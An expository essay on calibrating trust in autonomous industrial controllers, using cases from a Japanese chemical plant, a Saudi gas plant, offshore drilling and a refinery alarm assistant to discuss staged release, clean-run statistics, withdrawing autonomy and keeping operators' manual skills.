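Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, such as leaving the agent to run. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, which leads people to rely on the agent appropriately. People who trust automation too much rely on it where it fails, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did when they failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course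 for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust means losing the benefits of automation, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

Trust that matches an agent's average reliability can still be wrong at critical moments. Suppose an agent chooses a good pump rate 99.9% of the time in normal drilling but only 80% of the time while the crew is changing to heavier mud. A supervisor who trusts it equally in both conditions will check it too often during normal drilling or too little during the mud change. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, differing between an agent's functions and changing with the conditions.

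Managers cannot judge trust directly from behaviour, because a supervisor who distrusts an agent may still leave it running when too busy to take over. Questionnaires can also mislead, as in one experiment cited by Lee and See where people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Measuring whether supervisors check the agent's work is safer than asking how they feel about it.

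Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Engineers cannot read a learned controller the way they can read a set of rules, so trust in it depends heavily on its performance.

### Staged release at a Japanese chemical plant

Staged release lets a company collect evidence about an agent's performance before much depends on the agent. The agent first controls a simulated plant, then gives advice, then controls part of the process, and finally all of it.

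ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, introduced a learned controller in stages at its Yokkaichi plant. Operators had been adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not balance the liquid level against the use of waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the project. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored the coverage.

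Engineers trained the controller on a simulator and trained it further if its energy benefit was unclear or they could not explain its behaviour. For the next six months it only advised, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. On 17 January 2022 it began moving the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and protective systems active. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year it used about 40% less steam than manual control, and according to Control Global it has now run for more than four years.

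The operators' feelings about the AI changed more than the evidence of its safety did. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff later put its reliability at "100%". Neither the early nerves nor the later comfort is evidence of how safe the controller is. But the calls make the lack of takeovers harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody needed to take over, or perhaps someone on the phone persuaded them not to. A company should record requests to stop an agent as well as actual takeovers.

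It should also write down the criteria for each stage before it starts, since people will be keen to move on after a few good weeks. For a plant like this one, they might be:

| Stage | Move forward when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent stays within limits in every planned fault, and engineers can explain its unusual moves | A test breaks a limit |
| Advice only | Operators have accepted its settings in all the usual conditions, and engineers have explained each refusal | An operator refuses a setting that would have caused harm |
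| Control of part of the process | It has enough clean runs to support the required failure rate | It breaks a limit, triggers a protective function, or someone takes over for a reason nobody can explain |
| Control of the whole process | | Any of the above happens, or the software or raw material changes |

The record from the advice stage shows how often the controller's settings fail when operators review them, but the company needs to know how often they would fail without review. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point about approvals for software agents. If operators refuse 10 of 1,000 settings and the other 990 work, the column has a perfect record, but the controller may have been wrong ten times. Each refusal should count as a failure unless engineers can show that the setting would have been harmless.

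### Several agents on one unit at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project, in which several learned controllers run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit removes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the two gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so the plant can reuse it. Using more amine and steam cleans the natural gas more thoroughly but costs more, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the gas's composition.

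The agents act alone and use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller. Yokogawa trained them on a plant simulator, then evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers tested how the agents responded to a wide range of disturbances and behaved near their limits. Yokogawa then introduced them section by section, in three phases, until they controlled the unit's core process. Neither account mentions a period when operators entered the agents' settings by hand, as they did at Yokkaichi.

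Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system. Engineer Live reports that the interlocks, which automatically block or stop dangerous actions, stayed intact, so they still protect the plant if an agent makes a mistake.

Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, that the process is more stable, and that operators intervene much less. These are the companies' own preliminary results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they were announced. Yokogawa does not say how many agents there are, how long the measurement lasted or what period it used for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from the agents.

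Interventions may have dropped because operators have fewer problems to correct or because they have stopped looking for them. Knowing how often the unit approached a limit and whether anyone noticed would help show which.

Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated but does not explain what the other agents do when an operator switches one off, which matters in a takeover.

### What 300 clean runs prove

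Suppose that an agent has completed n runs without a failure, and that every run has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this good would still occur one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After n runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 cases. For ten clean runs, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact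 figure is 25.9%.

The agent's true error rate may be far below the 1% bound. But at 1%, an agent that made 200 adjustments in a shift would get two wrong on average.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a run. The 35 days at Yokkaichi contained 3,360 periods of 15 minutes, the interval at which operators used to adjust the valves. The bound is about 0.09% if each period counts as a run and 8.2% if each day does. The lower figure is far too optimistic, because a controller that copes at 10:00 will almost certainly cope at 10:15, when the weather and the raw material have hardly changed. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example, and concluded that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely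 optimistic".

A record can also be clean because nobody looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm whenever it claims to have found none, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. On a rig, an agent might crack the rock slightly several times without anyone recording a failure, because the crew noticed no loss of drilling mud.

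### New conditions and new software

An agent's clean record is evidence only about the conditions it ran in. Drug safety specialists can calculate the 3/n bound separately for subgroups such as age groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 15 of an agent's 300 clean runs took place in storms, its failure rate in storms could still be 18%. For the same reason, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components in safety-related systems, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

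Experience in other conditions still has some value. In an autonomous vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios in the old conditions can replace about 120 in the new ones. The new conditions were milder, with 9% adverse scenarios instead of 14%. An agent that moves from a land rig to a floating one faces harder conditions, so its old record should count for less.

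Updates cause a similar problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a thoroughly retrained model as a change that can alter a vehicle's failure rate. At Yokkaichi, the 35-day record belongs to the first version of the controller. A modified version took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS agreed to adopt the technology officially after almost a year of field testing, according to Yokogawa (2023). That year is much better evidence about the new version than the 35 days are. When Yokogawa interviewed staff, they were working on another model and planned to return to the current one if it did not work, which is a sensible precaution.

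### The 99% autonomous well section at Peregrino

SLB (2024) announced that its software had drilled 99% of a 2.6-kilometre well section in autonomous mode from Equinor's Peregrino C platform off Brazil. The software steered the bit, controlled the drilling and automated work on the rig floor. The 99% measures how much the crew used this mode. SLB does not report how often people intervened or how close the well came to its limits, so the figure is weak evidence of safety.

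SLB's *Unlocking potential* gives the section's length as 2,695.5 metres, which leaves about 27 metres outside autonomous mode. SLB does not explain what happened in those 27 metres. The reason may have been harmless, such as a test. But if the software stopped where the rock changed suddenly and the driller had to take over, those metres would be better evidence of the software's abilities than the rest of the section.

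Measuring by distance also leaves out work that adds no depth, such as connections, in which the crew adds a length of pipe. Only 70% of connections used the automated sequence. The other 30% do not affect the 99% figure, although connections often involve stopping the pumps, which changes the pressure in the well. SLB also reports that drilling was 60% faster over five wells, which is commercially valuable but does not measure safety either.

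A count of overrides would be more useful because it shows whether people had to step in. JPT describes a Norwegian well section in which an automated platform sent all the steering commands while engineers watched from land, and no override was required. That is only one section, and if a whole section counts as one run, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

### Alarm predictions at Port Arthur

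Advisory systems need similar scrutiny because operators must decide which warnings to act on. Honeywell (2025) reported on a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The assistant predicts alarms, and operators decide what to do. On a unit that turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke, it forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. When the product went on sale, Honeywell (2026) gave an average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilot phase, in which Chevron also took part. The product uses language models to analyse plant data and advise operators.

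An average lead time of 12 minutes can hide warnings that come too late, since four warnings of 2 minutes and one of 52 have the same average. Honeywell also doesn't report the number of false alarms or missed events. Operators should take every warning seriously if five out of six were right, but they would soon ignore the assistant if only five out of 200 were. If the unit had 50 alarm incidents during the pilot, 45 of them came without a warning.

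Even counting false alarms is difficult once operators act on the predictions. If they respond to a warning and no alarm follows, they may have prevented it or there may never have been a problem. Engineers can tell the two apart by first running the assistant for a few weeks with its predictions hidden from operators, then comparing those predictions with the alarms that occur. The plant's ordinary alarms still protect it during this period.

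Such a trial matters more if software will act on its own predictions, because a false prediction could then disturb the plant, whereas one from the assistant wastes an operator's time. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* describes another Honeywell platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Staff at Yokkaichi said they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation if anything went wrong. But normal operation of that column meant adjusting two valves by hand about 48 times in a twelve-hour shift. After more than four years, some operators may never have done it, and those who have may be out of practice.

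Regular manual practice is the obvious remedy. Each of the plant's four crews could run one calm shift a month with the controller off. That is 4 of about 60 shifts, so the plant would lose roughly 7% of the steam saving. Bainbridge's account of operators who overshoot after a long period of watching supports the idea, but nobody seems to have published how much manual practice operators of a controller like this one need. ENEOS could find out by recording how far the liquid level swings in each practice session. If the swings get larger over the months, the sessions are too far apart.

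Simulator drills let people practise handling faults, which they do not learn from calm shifts. At Peregrino, crews began practising their wells on simulators in 2020 to learn the rig's controls, automation and procedures. SLB does not compare them with crews without simulator training, so this shows only that they had a chance to become familiar with the system. Drills should include automation failures, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome automation complacency. Instructors can then check whether crews notice a fault sooner than they did in the previous drill.

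Displays of uncertainty could help supervisors adjust their trust as the agent's ability changes from hour to hour. A line on the screen showing the level the controller predicted for 15 minutes ahead might have reassured the operators who phoned about the strange valve movements, or rightly alarmed them. The evidence for such displays is weak. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduce the harm from failures, and *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, describes research on how trust becomes calibrated as "rather scarce". A centre should test whether a new display makes its supervisors take over more often when the agent is wrong and less often when it is right.

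Incident reviews give everyone the same facts, which matters because, as Lee and See note, reputation and gossip shape the trust of people with no direct experience. A night crew that hears the agent "went mad on Tuesday" needs to know which sensor failed and which functions depended on it. Studying ordinary operation can also improve an agent. Yokogawa used ENEOS's data on how the controller behaved at Yokkaichi to build the more stable version of April 2022. The plant did not measure operators' trust, so it is less clear that reviews improve it.

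### Withdrawing autonomy after a failure

After a serious failure, an agent should go back to only giving advice until engineers know the cause. They can then let the agent resume the functions that were not involved. If a bad flow reading led the agent to raise the pump rate, every function that uses that reading should stay at the advice stage, but the agent can resume pipe handling.

Suppose the company requires 300 clean runs, and the agent fails on run 50. Engineers fix the fault and want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the fix changed nothing. With one failure, it takes about 473 runs in total to support a failure rate below 1%, so the agent needs 423 more instead of 300. If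 it had failed on run 250, it would need only 223 more by this method. A careful company would require either 300 more runs or the number this method gives, whichever is larger.

Good agents will sometimes lose their autonomy under such a rule. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, needs 700 runs on average to complete 300 in a row without a failure. Managers should plan enough staff for the periods when agents lack autonomy. Otherwise, supervisors will be under pressure to describe a failure as something else. Someone without a production target should decide whether a run counts as a failure, as with decisions to loosen a threshold.

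There is little evidence on how well withdrawing autonomy works in practice. Yokkaichi's operators could always switch the controller off, but neither Yokogawa nor Control Global describes a case in which the plant withdrew the controller's autonomy after a failure. Havtil's order to Equinor over the Novos drilling system was milder than withdrawal. It stopped the system from spreading to more rigs but did not remove it from those that already had it.

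### Data that would justify a wider envelope

A company that wants to give an agent more freedom should publish, for each software version and type of operating condition:

- the number of runs, and how it defined a run
- every refusal, takeover and request to stop, with the reason
- how close the process came to its limits, and how often protective functions acted
- missed problems and false alarms
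- the same figures for people doing the job by hand

The last item matters because an agent that fails once in 500 runs may be an improvement if crews fail once in 100.

The runs also have to be relevant to the new limits. If the mud pump agent can currently go up to 2,150 litres a minute and engineers want to allow 2,200, a thousand clean runs at 2,000 are weak evidence. The engineers need results from between 2,150 and 2,200, first on a simulator and then from proposals that supervisors approved.

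Even with 300 clean runs in that range, the company should widen the envelope gradually. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the runs began, the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs after n clean ones is:

m / (n + m + 1)

For the next 30 runs this is 30 / 331, or about 9%, and for the next 300 it is 50%. The company could therefore start with 30 runs on one rig and review them before continuing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach for aircraft. Test flights cannot show that a new type will fly safely for its whole life, but they can support confidence in a small fleet for the first six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

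Counting clean runs cannot establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time. It would take about three million clean runs to show that an agent causes a blowout less than once in a million, and no drilling company will collect that many with one version of the software. Before raising the limit to 2,200, engineers also have to show that the independent protection would still act in time if the agent made its worst mistake at that limit.
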